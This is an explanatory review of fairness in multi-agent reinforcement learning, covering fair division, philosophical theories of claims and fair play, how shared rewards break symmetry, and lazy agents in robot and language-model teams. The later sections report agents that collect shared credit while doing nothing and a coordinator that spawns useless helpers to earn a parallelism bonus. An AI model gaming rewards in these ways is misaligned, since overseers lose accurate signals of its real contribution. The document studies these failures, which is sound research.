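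Each of the three claimants values the whole stock at 30, so a proportional share is worth 10. Suppose claimant 1 gets good 1, claimant 2 gets goods 2 and 3, and claimant 3 gets good 4. Each values their own bundle at 10, so the allocation is proportional. But claimant 1 values claimant 2's bundle at 12 and envies it. If claimant 1 instead gets goods 2 and 3, claimant 2 gets good 4, and claimant 3 gets good 1, nobody envies anyone.

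When values add up in this way, every envy-free allocation is also proportional. If none of the $n$ bundles is worth more to a claimant than their own, their own must be worth at least the average.

Sometimes neither standard is achievable. If two people want a single item, one gets nothing. Amanatidis and colleagues describe two responses. One is to draw lots, which is fair in expectation. The other is to accept a weaker standard, such as *envy-freeness up to one good*, which allows a claimant to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Letting claimants take turns to pick their favourite remaining good always meets this standard. Whoever picks first never envies the others, because they choose earlier in every round. Someone who picks later may envy the first claimant, but would not if that claimant's first pick were removed.

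When the reward is shared, every division of the work passes the test for envy. Robot A receives the same reward whether it always operates the machine or never does, so it would gain nothing by swapping places with B. The test can distinguish between divisions only if an analyst applies it to the robots' individual results. A robot that always operates the machine then envies its partner and gets less than half the total, so that arrangement fails both standards, while taking turns passes both.

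Fair division also needs a list of what to divide. In the machine example there is one, because the designer knows in advance that there will be 100 rounds of operating the machine to assign. Where such a list exists, it may be simplest to assign the tasks directly and let the agents learn how to do them.

The pursuit-evasion task has no such list. The pursuers produce the captures themselves, and how many they make depends on the roles they have learned. Suppose a team in which two pursuers herd the evader towards the third makes 90 captures in 100 episodes, all by the third. An allocator can't give each pursuer 30 of them. The team would have to learn a different way of hunting, which might produce 20 captures each or 32 each. Grupen and colleagues therefore try to change how the agents behave, rather than redistribute the outcomes afterwards.

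### Studies that look alike

Studies labeled "cooperative" can address different kinds of problems. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses Grupen and colleagues' work on shared rewards under the same heading as several studies of agents or users with separate interests. Grupen and colleagues distinguish these problems more sharply and class two earlier studies as resource allocation, which the studies' reward structures support.

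One of the two is *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang and Shah, 2014). Zhang and Shah assume that the agents cooperate, but give each its own reward function and say they have "local interests". In their test, the agents are four work cells on a factory line, which hold 20 units of a resource between them and can pass units to their neighbours. A cell's reward depends on how many partly finished products it processes. Zhang and Shah compute a single policy for the whole line from a known model of the factory, so no agent learns. Their fairness criterion puts the worst-off cell first and gives the average reward a small weight.

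| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 180 | 198 | 216 | 235 | 830 |
| Highest total | 117 | 184 | 291 | 444 | 1,036 |
| Fair policy | 251 | 251 | 251 | 251 | 1,002 |

The first row works like a disagreement point because it shows what each cell gets without transfers. The policy with the highest total leaves cells 1 and 2 worse off than that, so they would reject it in a negotiation. The fair policy leaves every cell better off than in the first row and lowers the total by only about 3%.

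But the cells are not really independent parties. Zhang and Shah explain that the worst-performing cell largely determines the output of the whole line. So the factory's owner would want balanced cells even without caring about fairness, and the sum of the cells' rewards is a poor measure of what the owner wants.

The other study is by Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*. A central allocator distributes units of a resource, such as police officers or job advertisements, among groups of people. Each group $i$ contains $c_i$ candidates, the people the allocator wants to reach. If the allocator sends $v_i$ units to the group and these reach $\text{disc}(v_i, c_i)$ candidates, a candidate's chance of being reached is

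$$f_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{disc}(v_i, c_i)}{c_i}\right]$$

The allocation is fair if this chance differs by no more than a chosen amount $\alpha$ between any two groups. Suppose there are 12 units for two groups with 10 and 30 candidates, and every unit reaches a candidate. If each group gets 6 units, candidates have a 60% chance in the smaller group and a 20% chance in the larger one. If the smaller group gets 3 units and the larger gets 9, candidates in both have a 30% chance. Both allocations reach 12 people.

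The allocator is the only learner here, and it has to use the number of candidates it reaches in each group to estimate how many there are. The groups take no actions and receive no rewards. The definition doesn't require them to have valuations, so it applies equally to a job advertisement, which people may want to see, and an arrest, which they don't want. Elzayn and colleagues regard their problem as technically quite distinct from classical fair division. Their standard is closer to team fairness, which also concerns whether group membership affects outcomes, but it applies to the recipients of a resource rather than to members of a team.

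*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) studies several learning agents that compete for resources only one can use at a time. Each agent's reward from the environment depends only on the resources it holds. In one task, four agents move around a small grid with a single resource, and an agent earns 1 for each step it spends on the resource's square. Grupen and colleagues mention the study alongside research on social dilemmas, but this task is a division problem in which the agents learn how to divide. It doesn't meet the test for a dilemma, because an agent that hogs the resource takes reward from the others but need not lower the total. Selfish agents kept the resource in use more than any other agents in the experiment.

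Jiang and Lu also trained agents on the average of everyone's rewards, which turns the same task into a shared-reward problem. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Time resource was in use | Least-served agent's time | Best-served agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| Shared average, separate control | 84% | 5% | 46% |
| Shared average, one central controller | 61% | 0% | 53% |
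| Jiang and Lu's fairness method | 90% | 18% | 28% |

Sharing the reward did not lead to equal use of the resource. When the agents were controlled separately, the best-served agent had the resource about nine times as long as the least-served one. Use was less lopsided than among selfish agents, but that isn't good evidence that sharing a reward makes agents fair. The average reward is the same whoever holds the resource, and Jiang and Lu argue that dividing the resource inevitably wastes some time, so a team that maximized the average would have a reason not to take turns. They also found that the average was hard for individual agents to optimize, so the more even division may partly reflect imperfect learning.

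The separate interests may also belong to the system's users rather than to its agents. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems such as traffic lights, in which the agents control the lights and the users are the people in the cars. The environment produces a reward vector with one entry per user, and the system's objective is a welfare function, which combines the users' results into one score. The agents thus share the goal of dividing benefits fairly among users whose interests conflict.

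To classify a system, a designer therefore has to check what each agent's reward depends on, and then whether anyone outside the team has a separate stake in the results, because knowing that the agents cooperate isn't enough. A system can also involve several of these problems at once. For example, two firms might train their robots on a shared reward but bargain over who pays for wear on the robots.

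| Setting | Whose interests differ | What is divided | What fairness is for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | The agents', since each learns from its own reward | The gains and costs of cooperation | Giving agents a motive to cooperate | Everyone defects, or a free rider exploits the cooperators |
| Bargaining | Parties that can each refuse | The gains from an agreement | Choosing among agreements that all would accept | Talks fail, or a party misstates its preferences to get more |
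| Fair division | Claimants who value things differently | A stock of goods or tasks | Meeting each claimant's entitlement | No proportional or envy-free allocation exists |
| Shared-reward team | Not the agents', but possibly those of owners, users or human teammates | Roles, burdens and successes that arise from learned behaviour | Protecting people with a stake, or using every agent's capacity | One agent gets the successes or bears the burdens, and the team score gives no sign of it |

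## Deciding what is distributed and who has a claim to it

When all the agents in a team receive the same reward, any inequality between them must lie in something else their behaviour produces, such as which agents make the captures or wear out first. To judge whether the team is fair, a designer has to decide which of these things matter and who has a claim to them.

### What can be unequal

At least six things can differ between agents that share a reward:

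- *Recorded successes*: one pursuer may make most of the captures.
- *Effort and wear*: one robot may always be the one that operates the machine.
- *Risk*: one drone in a search team may always take the route closest to the fire.
- *Idle time*: one service robot may stand still while the others complete every request.
- *Access to a preferred role*: one delivery robot may always get the short indoor route that every owner would want for their own robot.
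- *Chances to learn*: a pursuer that always herds gets little practice at making captures.

These measures can disagree about who is worst off. In the task that Grupen and colleagues used, every pursuer always moves at full speed, so all three travel the same distance however unequal their captures are. Suppose instead that pursuers could slow down to save power, and that they had to hit the evader to capture it. Ten hunts might then produce this record:

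| | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Distance travelled | 9 km | 9 km | 3 km |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Pursuer 3 looks best off if we consider only captures and distance travelled, because it made all ten captures and travelled the least. Each capture was also a collision, so pursuer 3 may be the worst off if collisions cause damage.

Idle time is just as ambiguous. Wang and Xie describe an idle service robot as neglected, but it also suffers the least wear. Relying on a single measure can also mislead. In their chase task, a predator that lags behind for most of the chase and catches up near the end can earn almost as much total reward as its teammates, although it did little to help catch the prey.

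In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, an agent's outcome can be the tasks it completes, the items it secures or its own return. Their measure flags any agent whose outcome is far above or below the team's average. They suggest scoring the two kinds of deviation separately, because the direction often matters in applications. For example, completing many tasks is good for an agent whose client gets paid for each one, but bad for a robot that wears out.

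### Who could be wronged

Suppose one company owns both robots in the machine example, and how they divide the work affects nobody else. If A always operates the machine, A wears out sooner and B lasts longer, but the company bears all the costs and receives all the gains. The robots are tools, so there is no second party whose treatment could be compared with the company's.

Agents can also represent people, such as drivers, patients or clients. For example, two scheduling agents might book scans for different clinics and share a reward for every scan booked. If one agent always takes the slots freed by cancellations, the other clinic's patients wait longer, even though both agents receive the same reward.

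Treating agents equally doesn't guarantee that the people they act for are treated equally. If one agent acts for 30 patients at one clinic, another acts for 10 at a second clinic, and 20 appointments are available, giving each agent 10 appointments serves a third of the first group and all of the second. Giving them 15 and 5 serves half of each. Conversely, if the agents swapped clinics every day, a lasting inequality between the agents might even out among the patients.

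The third possibility is that agents have interests of their own. People disagree about whether any current AI model does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that it was unsure whether Claude is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, but that the possibility warranted caution. In October it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the ban covers only extreme cases. Suleyman (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs are not conscious and have no innate preferences, and that training them to believe otherwise could make them impossible to control. He cites William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola among those who think AIs may deserve protection.

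This dispute is about systems like Claude, but the simulated pursuers are far simpler programs. Even if a language model had interests, unequal roles would harm it only if it had a stake in making captures or avoiding work. It might also be hard to count the claimants, because the four agents in Jha and colleagues' teams are copies of one model. If that model is a single moral patient, inequality between its copies is not inequality between separate parties.

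### Claims in proportion to their strength

The philosopher John Broome bases his theory of fairness on *claims*. A claim is a reason why someone should receive a good, where the reason is a duty owed to that person. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of students, who have a claim to good teaching. Someone who needs an onion for dinner usually has no claim to one from a stranger. Claims can come from sources such as needs, rights or debts of gratitude, but Broome doesn't give a complete list.

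Broome holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". (The proportional standard in fair division is different, since it gives everyone an equal share by their own valuation.) When claims are equally strong, fairness requires equal treatment, but not that anyone get anything. If a doctor can treat either one patient or two others, and all three have equal claims, treating nobody would be perfectly fair. Broome thinks claims should also be satisfied, but as a separate moral requirement, and he allows other reasons to outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway.

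Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, objects that Broome's formula makes fairness too easy to achieve. Someone who owes £50 each to two people and burns all his money has treated them equally but not fairly. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, try to repair the theory. Suppose someone owes 20 to one person and 60 to another but has only 40 left. On Broome's formula, paying them 5 and 15 is as fair as paying them 10 and 30, because both divisions satisfy the two claims to the same degree. Wintein and Heilmann add a requirement to satisfy claims as far as possible and give it priority, so only paying 10 and 30 is fair.

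Suppose the two robots belong to different owners with equal claims to the gains. In a single round, leaving the machine idle is perfectly fair on Broome's account, but wasteful. One compromise is to toss a coin to choose whose robot operates it, which gives the owners equal chances but unequal results (−1 and 2).

Over 100 rounds the compromise is unnecessary, because taking turns gives both owners the same total and wastes nothing. If the owners tossed a single coin to choose a permanent operator, they would again have equal chances, but one would be worse off than the other in every round. Wintein and Heilmann's version also rules out leaving the machine idle if the owners together have a claim to everything it can produce.

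If the claims are unequal, the owners also have to settle what the claims are to. Suppose A's owner has twice as strong a claim because of greater need. If the claim is to the gains, A should operate the machine in about 44 rounds and B in 56, so that their owners get 68 and 32. If the claim is to be spared the work, A should be idle about twice as often as B, which means A operates in 33 rounds and B in 67, and their owners get 101 and −1. Broome's formula doesn't determine which reading is right. Piller accepts that applying the theory requires further ethical judgement about what people have claims to.

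Some burdens, such as a single dangerous job, can't be rotated. For these, Broome suggests a lottery in which each person's chance of being spared reflects the strength of their claim. Hooker finds this implausible when claims are very unequal. If one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, giving the second person even a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting it seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because a lottery risks ignoring the strong claim, which would be much more unfair than ignoring the weak one.

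### Sharing the burdens of a joint venture

Another account starts from people's participation in a scheme. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the *principle of fair play* in 1955, which holds that people who have restricted their own freedom for a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefited. Arneson (2011) gives the example in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness* of farmers who take turns standing guard against bandits, where a farmer who sleeps safely while others keep watch owes them a turn.

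In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons compares Hart's version of the principle with one that John Rawls published in 1964. In Rawls's version, anyone who has accepted the benefits of a cooperative scheme has a duty to do their part under certain conditions. The scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it, cooperation must involve some sacrifice, the benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and it must be possible for someone to shirk and still enjoy them.

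If robot A always operates the machine, its owner loses 100 over 100 rounds. The scheme doesn't benefit both owners, so A's owner has no duty of fair play to keep it going. If the robots take turns, both owners gain, and each has a duty to let their robot take its turn. If A operates for the first 50 rounds, its owner has −50 and B's owner has 100 at that point, and it would be unfair for B's owner to withdraw B then.

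B's owner might reply that the machine would run just as well without B, so the benefits don't depend on everyone's cooperation. Rawls requires that they do, but Simmons thinks this condition is unnecessary. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn-watering to protect its water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. In his view, a member who waters anyway still takes advantage of the others. Simmons also thinks it is fair for people to carry burdens in proportion to the benefits they are allowed.

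People can disagree about whether someone has accepted a benefit or merely received it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes an objection by Robert Nozick, in which neighbours start a public-address system and assign each of 365 residents a day to run it. Nozick doubts that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts must give up a day for a scheme that others set up. In the robot scheme, an owner who entered B to get the gains has accepted them, but an owner who didn't know about the scheme has not.

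The robots themselves accept nothing, and an idle robot is not shirking, since it acts on a policy that raised its reward in training. Both accounts apply to the owners, and neither applies if one company owns both robots. Broome's account can also cover people outside the scheme, such as patients who have a claim to treatment but have contributed nothing to the team's work. (Whether contribution itself strengthens a claim is a further question.)

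### The division-of-labour objection

If the agents are tools, a critic can say that unequal roles are only a division of labour. Two pursuers herd and a third captures because this works well against a fast evader, and Grupen and colleagues found that such roles became necessary as the pursuers got slower. The herders receive the full reward for every capture. On this view, the reward vector only records who did what, and an unequal one is no more unjust than one tool in a workshop cutting more wood than another.

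One reply is that the agents represent people. As a point about fairness, this succeeds where the division of roles affects what those people get. Grupen and colleagues chose pursuit-evasion partly because it let them simulate aspects of social and economic systems, such as shared goals and differences in skill. But the simulated pursuers don't represent anyone, so their unequal captures don't wrong anyone. The results matter for fairness as a model of what could happen in a team whose agents do represent people.

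A second reply is that idle capacity is waste, which is a point about efficiency. If two robots handle every request while a third stands idle, the company could get more work done by using the third, or save money by selling it. Selling it would end the waste without making anyone's treatment fairer.

The third reply is that a team relying on one member is fragile. Suppose A operates the machine for 80 rounds and then breaks down, and B has never learned to operate it. The team then earns 80 instead of 100. This is also a point about efficiency, and it supports giving B practice rather than an equal share of the work. If A normally operated the machine in 95 of the 100 rounds and B in 5, B might have enough practice to take over if A failed, but the individual results would still be −85 for A and 185 for B.

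Researchers often give reasons of efficiency and fairness together. Nguyen and colleagues describe teams in which a few agents gain early advantages and the rest carry "persistent burden", and they call the outcomes brittle, hard to justify and out of line with what stakeholders expect. Brittleness is a problem of efficiency, while the other two are problems of fairness if the stakeholders have claims. Wang and Xie object, among other things, that the idle robot lowers the quality of service, which could be a problem of either kind. The team is inefficient if every client waits longer, and it may also be unfair if only the clients in one district do.

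The distinction matters when equality makes a team perform worse. A designer who wants equality only to avoid waste and fragility should accept unequal roles if the unequal team performs better and can survive a failure. If people have claims, the designer has to weigh better performance against unfairness to them.

### Choosing sensitive variables

Team fairness requires the distribution of rewards to be independent of the agents' sensitive variables, so someone has to decide which variables are sensitive. Grupen and colleagues base this choice on performance. They treat speed as non-sensitive because it affects how well an agent does, and identity or membership of a minority group as sensitive because it should not. The choice was easy because their pursuers were otherwise identical.

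In other teams, starting with the claimants is safer. For each feature that differs between agents, the designer can ask whether it changes the strength of anyone's claim to what is being distributed. A robot's serial number doesn't change anyone's claim, but a contract might if one client has paid for twice as much service as another. A client's neighbourhood affects travel times and so performance, but living far from the depot doesn't obviously weaken a claim to service. Neighbourhood would then be sensitive, although the performance rule would class it as non-sensitive.

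Skill is a hard case because it can be a good reason for giving someone a task without changing what they are owed. Hooker discusses Broome's example of a mission that will probably kill whoever is sent. One candidate's talents make the mission more likely to succeed, but she is no more likely to survive than the others. Broome holds that all the candidates have an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness calls for a lottery with equal chances. The mission's importance may justify sending the talented candidate anyway, but it doesn't make sending her fair. If skill is non-sensitive for every purpose, a team could give its most skilled members all the dangerous work and still count as fair.

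The case for considering skill may be stronger when the thing distributed is an advantage. Broome thinks players should toss a coin for a favourable starting position, even if a win for one of them would please more people. Hooker replies that some sports award such advantages for past performance, as when the basketball team with the best regular-season record gets home-court advantage in the playoffs. He thinks this is no less fair than a coin toss if the point of the contest is to test skill. A shared-reward team usually isn't meant to test its agents' skill, so Hooker's argument doesn't show that the most skilled agent deserves the preferred role.

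Differences in skill can also reflect differences in people's circumstances. Imagine delivery agents that each act for one driver, with ten drivers in the north of a city and ten in the south. Eight of the northern drivers have fast vans, but only two of the southern drivers do. The team's policy gives 10 paid jobs to each fast van and 5 to each slow one.

| | Fast vans | Slow vans | Average jobs per driver |
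|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| South | 2 | 8 | 6 |

A driver's district still helps predict how many jobs they get, even though it makes no difference among vans of the same speed. If the drivers chose their vans freely, the difference in jobs may be acceptable, but if the southern drivers couldn't afford faster vans, treating speed as non-sensitive passes their disadvantage on to their earnings. Grupen and colleagues leave such indirect links between sensitive variables and outcomes to future work.

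Training can create differences in skill too. A pursuer that happens to make the first few captures may get more practice at capturing and become better at it. Its skill is then partly a result of the unequal distribution, so using that skill to justify the distribution would be circular.

Designers can sometimes assign roles by skill without letting skill determine who gains, if the owners who benefit compensate the owners whose agents bear the burden. Compensation can cover wear and lost income, but it can't make up for a mission that will probably kill the person sent on it.

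## How shared-reward training produces unequal roles

Agents that start out almost identical can end up in very different roles without being assigned them. This happens through *symmetry breaking*, in which an accidental difference between the agents changes what each must do to raise the team's reward, and training then enlarges that difference. The example of two robots with one machine is simple enough to show every step.

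### How chance picks the operator

Suppose A operates the machine with probability $p$ in each round and B with probability $q$, and neither remembers earlier rounds. The team earns 1 when exactly one robot operates the machine, so its expected reward is

$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

Training moves each probability in whichever direction raises $J$. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p$$

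A therefore learns to operate more often if B operates in fewer than half the rounds, and less often if B operates in more than half. B responds to A in the same way.

When both probabilities are 0.5, both slopes are zero and the expected reward is 0.5. This point is a *saddle*, a peak in one direction and a valley in another. If both probabilities rise by $d$, or both fall by $d$, the expected reward drops to $0.5 - 2d^2$. If one rises by $d$ and the other falls by $d$, the expected reward increases to $0.5 + 2d^2$, so from this point the robots can improve only by becoming different from each other.

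If A happens to start at 0.51 and B at 0.49, the slope is 0.02 for A and −0.02 for B. If each update moves a probability by a tenth of its slope, both probabilities get 20% farther from 0.5 with every update, until A's reaches 1 and B's reaches 0.

| Updates | A operates ($p$) | B operates ($q$) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
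| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 22 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the starting values had been reversed, B would have become the operator and the team would have earned just as much. In this model, the robot with the higher starting probability always becomes the operator, however small its lead.

Further training doesn't correct the result. At $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ the slopes are 1 and −1, so neither robot changes its behaviour. The formula uses only the sum of A's loss of 1 per round and B's gain of 2, so the gap between them can't push the robots towards a more even split.

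If the robots started with exactly equal probabilities, both probabilities would move to 0.5 under these equations and stay there, and the robots would earn half the possible reward. In practice, learning algorithms estimate the slopes from a sample of rounds, and random errors in the estimates soon make the probabilities unequal.

These robots can't learn to take turns because they can't tell one round from another. If they could tell odd rounds from even ones and learned a separate probability for each, the operator for odd rounds and the operator for even rounds would be determined separately, by chance. In half of all training runs the robots would end up taking turns, and in the other half one robot would operate the machine in every round.

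### Herders and a capturer

In the pursuit-evasion task, Grupen and colleagues gave each of the three pursuers its own neural network and trained them with either shared or individual reward. They then ran 100 test episodes at each speed for each of five random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices).

With individual reward, the capture rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, because they had learned only to chase it directly. Pursuers trained with a shared reward maintained their performance until their speed fell to about half the evader's.

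The shared-reward team did this by dividing into two herders and a capturer. No rule specified which agent would be the capturer. As with the robots, training could have given that role to any of the three, and the team would have earned the same reward.

The evidence for unequal captures is clearest at speed 1.0. Below 0.9, the shared-reward team's unfairness score was low as well. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to failure, since a team that catches nothing has no captures to divide unequally. Failure can't be the whole explanation, because they report that the team performed well down to 0.5. They also argue that roles became necessary at low speeds, since teams whose training ruled out fixed roles did much worse there. But because the unfairness scores were low at those speeds, it is unclear whether one pursuer still made most of the captures.

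Pursuers with individual reward also became unequal at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6. As captures got harder, only one pursuer still made any. The others never received a positive reward, so they gradually stopped chasing the evader and became unable to catch it. Their best option was then to leave the capture to the pursuer that could still make it. At lower speeds, no pursuer caught the evader and the inequality disappeared.

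When one pursuer makes nearly all the captures, the others may be herding the prey or may have stopped being useful. An analyst has to look at what the other pursuers do to tell which.

Roles can also be too rigid. A separate experiment in Grupen's dissertation compared a team whose pursuers could see everyone's position with one whose pursuers could see only themselves and the evader. Each pursuer with the limited view caught the evader from the same angle every time, which it could do without watching its teammates. This team failed at speeds of 0.8 and below, while the team with the full view succeeded down to 0.5. Pursuers with the full view also had preferred angles, but they adjusted their approach as their teammates moved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rigid roles, because the team with rigid roles also had less information.

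### Lazy agents and supporting roles

Team members that stop contributing were a known problem before research on team fairness began. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues described *lazy agents* in teams of two that learned from a single joint reward. One agent learns a useful policy first. When the second agent experiments, it interferes with the first and the team's reward falls, so the second agent learns to do little.

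Suppose a two-player soccer team learns from the number of goals it scores, and one player scores with 30% of its shots while the other scores with 10%. The team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average for each shot that the weaker player takes in place of the stronger one, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. It then gets no practice, so its scoring rate stays at 10%.

Laziness can also arise when an agent receives rewards it did nothing to earn. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, use a task in which four predators hunt two prey on a grid. A capture takes at least two predators, but all four receive 5 points for it. A predator wandering in a far corner gets the same reward as those that made the capture, so training reinforces the wandering.

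A supporting role can look like laziness in a record of individual results. In Checkers, a task that Sunehag and colleagues designed, a wall of lemons separates two players from apples. The first player earns the team 10 points per apple and loses it 10 per lemon. The second earns 1 per apple and loses 1 per lemon. The team does best if the second player clears a path through the lemons and leaves the apples to the first.

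Suppose the second player eats five lemons and the first then eats five apples. The team earns 45 points, with 50 recorded for the first player and −5 for the second. A lazy second player that never moved would have a better individual score of 0, but the first player would then have to eat the lemons, and the team would earn nothing.

Rules meant to withhold credit from lazy agents can make the same mistake. Pina and colleagues reward a predator for a capture only if it could see a prey just beforehand. A predator that drove the prey towards its teammates and then lost sight of it would get no reward.

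The idle robot in the machine example is different because, with only one machine, it has nothing useful to add, and the team would earn less if it tried. Laziness hurts a team's performance only when the team could do better if the agent learned to contribute.

Having all agents share one network can prevent laziness, because whatever one agent learns is available to the others. Sunehag and colleagues tested this in Fetch, where two agents carry items from one side of a map to the other. The team scores best when one agent collects an item while the other returns with one. On a map with a single narrow corridor, agents with separate networks suffered from laziness, but agents that shared a network and received an identity label learned the task perfectly.

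The label lets agents with the same network behave differently. This helped in another task, Switch, where two agents may meet head-on in a corridor and one has to back out. Like the two robots, these agents need some difference between them, because if both follow the same rule in the same situation, either both back out or neither does.

### Testing what an agent contributes

To find out whether an agent is useful, an analyst can disrupt it and see whether the team's reward falls. Grupen does this with a *concept bottleneck policy*. The agent's network must first estimate a set of concepts that people can understand, such as its own position, a teammate's orientation or whether the teammate is carrying soup. It then chooses an action from those estimates alone. Training penalizes wrong estimates as well as low rewards:

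$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $L_C$ is the error in the concept estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts (0.1 in the cooking experiments). Once training is over, Grupen replaces an estimate $\hat{c}$ with a fixed value $\bar{c}$, such as zero, and measures the loss of reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, \pi(\hat{c}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, \pi(\bar{c}))\right]$$

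If errors in an agent's estimates about its teammate reduce the team's reward, the agent was using those estimates to coordinate. An agent was probably lazy if the team loses no reward when its estimates about itself are wrong, since it is hard for an agent to do useful work without knowing where it is.

Grupen tested this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup. Each side of the kitchen had its own ingredients and tools, so the cooks could work together or separately. In one trained team, one cook brought the tomatoes and the other handled the dishes and deliveries. Disrupting what each believed about the other made the reward collapse. In another team, each cook made soup alone on its own side, and the same disruption did no harm.

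He then disrupted one concept at a time in the teams that did coordinate, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. When he trained new teams without that concept, they relied instead on whether the teammate was carrying soup. A division of labour that depends on a single cue may fail with an unfamiliar partner.

To study laziness, Grupen compared three teams of cooks. Disrupting the cooks' beliefs about themselves greatly reduced the reward when both were contributing, but had no effect for a cook that never moved. In the third team, where only one cook was productive but both shared a workspace, the reward fell slightly. Grupen uses the size of the fall to measure the *degree of laziness*. This interpretation is less certain for the third team, because a disrupted cook might lower the reward by getting in its partner's way, even if it had never contributed.

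The method can also identify agents' roles. In a capture-the-flag game between two teams of two, the red team found a dominant strategy after about 55 episodes. One red agent did worse only when Grupen disrupted its representations of itself, its own flag and the blue attacker, which suggested that it was defending. The other red agent's performance depended on its representations of both flags and all the other agents, as an attacker's would. Watching the agents play confirmed both roles.

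Correlated rewards can be a misleading sign of which agents depend on each other. In the Cleanup game, disrupting agents' beliefs made the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rise and fall together, which suggested that they were coordinating. A closer analysis showed that Agent 1 was relying on Agent 4, which cleaned the river. Agent 1 used Agent 4's movements to decide when to eat the apples that appeared. When Agent 1 lost track of those movements, it collided with Agent 2.

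### Lazy language models

The lazy agent, which contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit, has reappeared in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 review, lists it among five recurring failures. The review also describes an opposite design error, in which a bonus for parallel work leads a coordinating agent to create helpers that do nothing useful.

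*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined laziness in ReMA, an existing method for training two agents to solve maths problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same language model with different instructions. They take turns, and training gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is correct.

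After training, the reasoning agent often only summarized or copied what the planner had written, and sometimes left its reply blank. This happened even though the agents took turns, which might be expected to discourage laziness because an empty reply leaves the partner with less to work from.

To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to the text of one step and checked how much its predictions for the next step changed. The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the definition of mutual information. A small change means that the step had little effect. (A large change doesn't mean that the step was helpful, since a mistake can be influential too.)

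Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by teams built on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no training | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents after ReMA training | 74.4 | 52.0 |
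| One agent after ordinary training | 75.5 | 55.1 |

Zhang and colleagues point to the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 on MATH500, but that is only three problems out of 500. On average across the benchmarks, the two agents improved with training. The single agent did better still, which matters more than the MATH500 drop. With a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, the single agent's lead shrank to less than one point (58.1 against 57.2).

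Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the MATH500 score to 75.6 and narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

Shared credit alone doesn't explain this laziness. Zhang and colleagues trace part of it to the way ReMA averages each attempt's update over its number of turns:

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Here $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise contribute and $T$ is the number of turns. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, with the same $Z_t$ at the turn where they diverge. That update gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one, so training favours the shorter attempt. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent did have fewer turns.

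The researchers also say the bias favours short failed attempts because training penalizes them less. But dividing by a smaller $T$ makes the penalty larger, so their argument explains a drift towards short exchanges only when those exchanges succeed. Removing the averaging reduced the laziness but didn't end it, and the researchers combined this change with a method that credits each step by its influence.

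Shared credit can lead language-model agents to take on more distinct roles instead of making them idle. When Zarov and colleagues trained organisations of agents on a collective reward, lead roles in software-building tasks rose from about 1% to 11% of hires, and the leads did much of the engineering and passed information around their teams. The share of plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with separate building, testing and reviewing stages rose from 22% to 49%.

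These changes don't show that the new roles improved the results. On two of three coding benchmarks, the trained model did worse as an organisation than as a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, for example, it scored 41.6% as an organisation and 48.3% as a single agent. Training also penalised organisations for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the number of agents partly reflects that rule.

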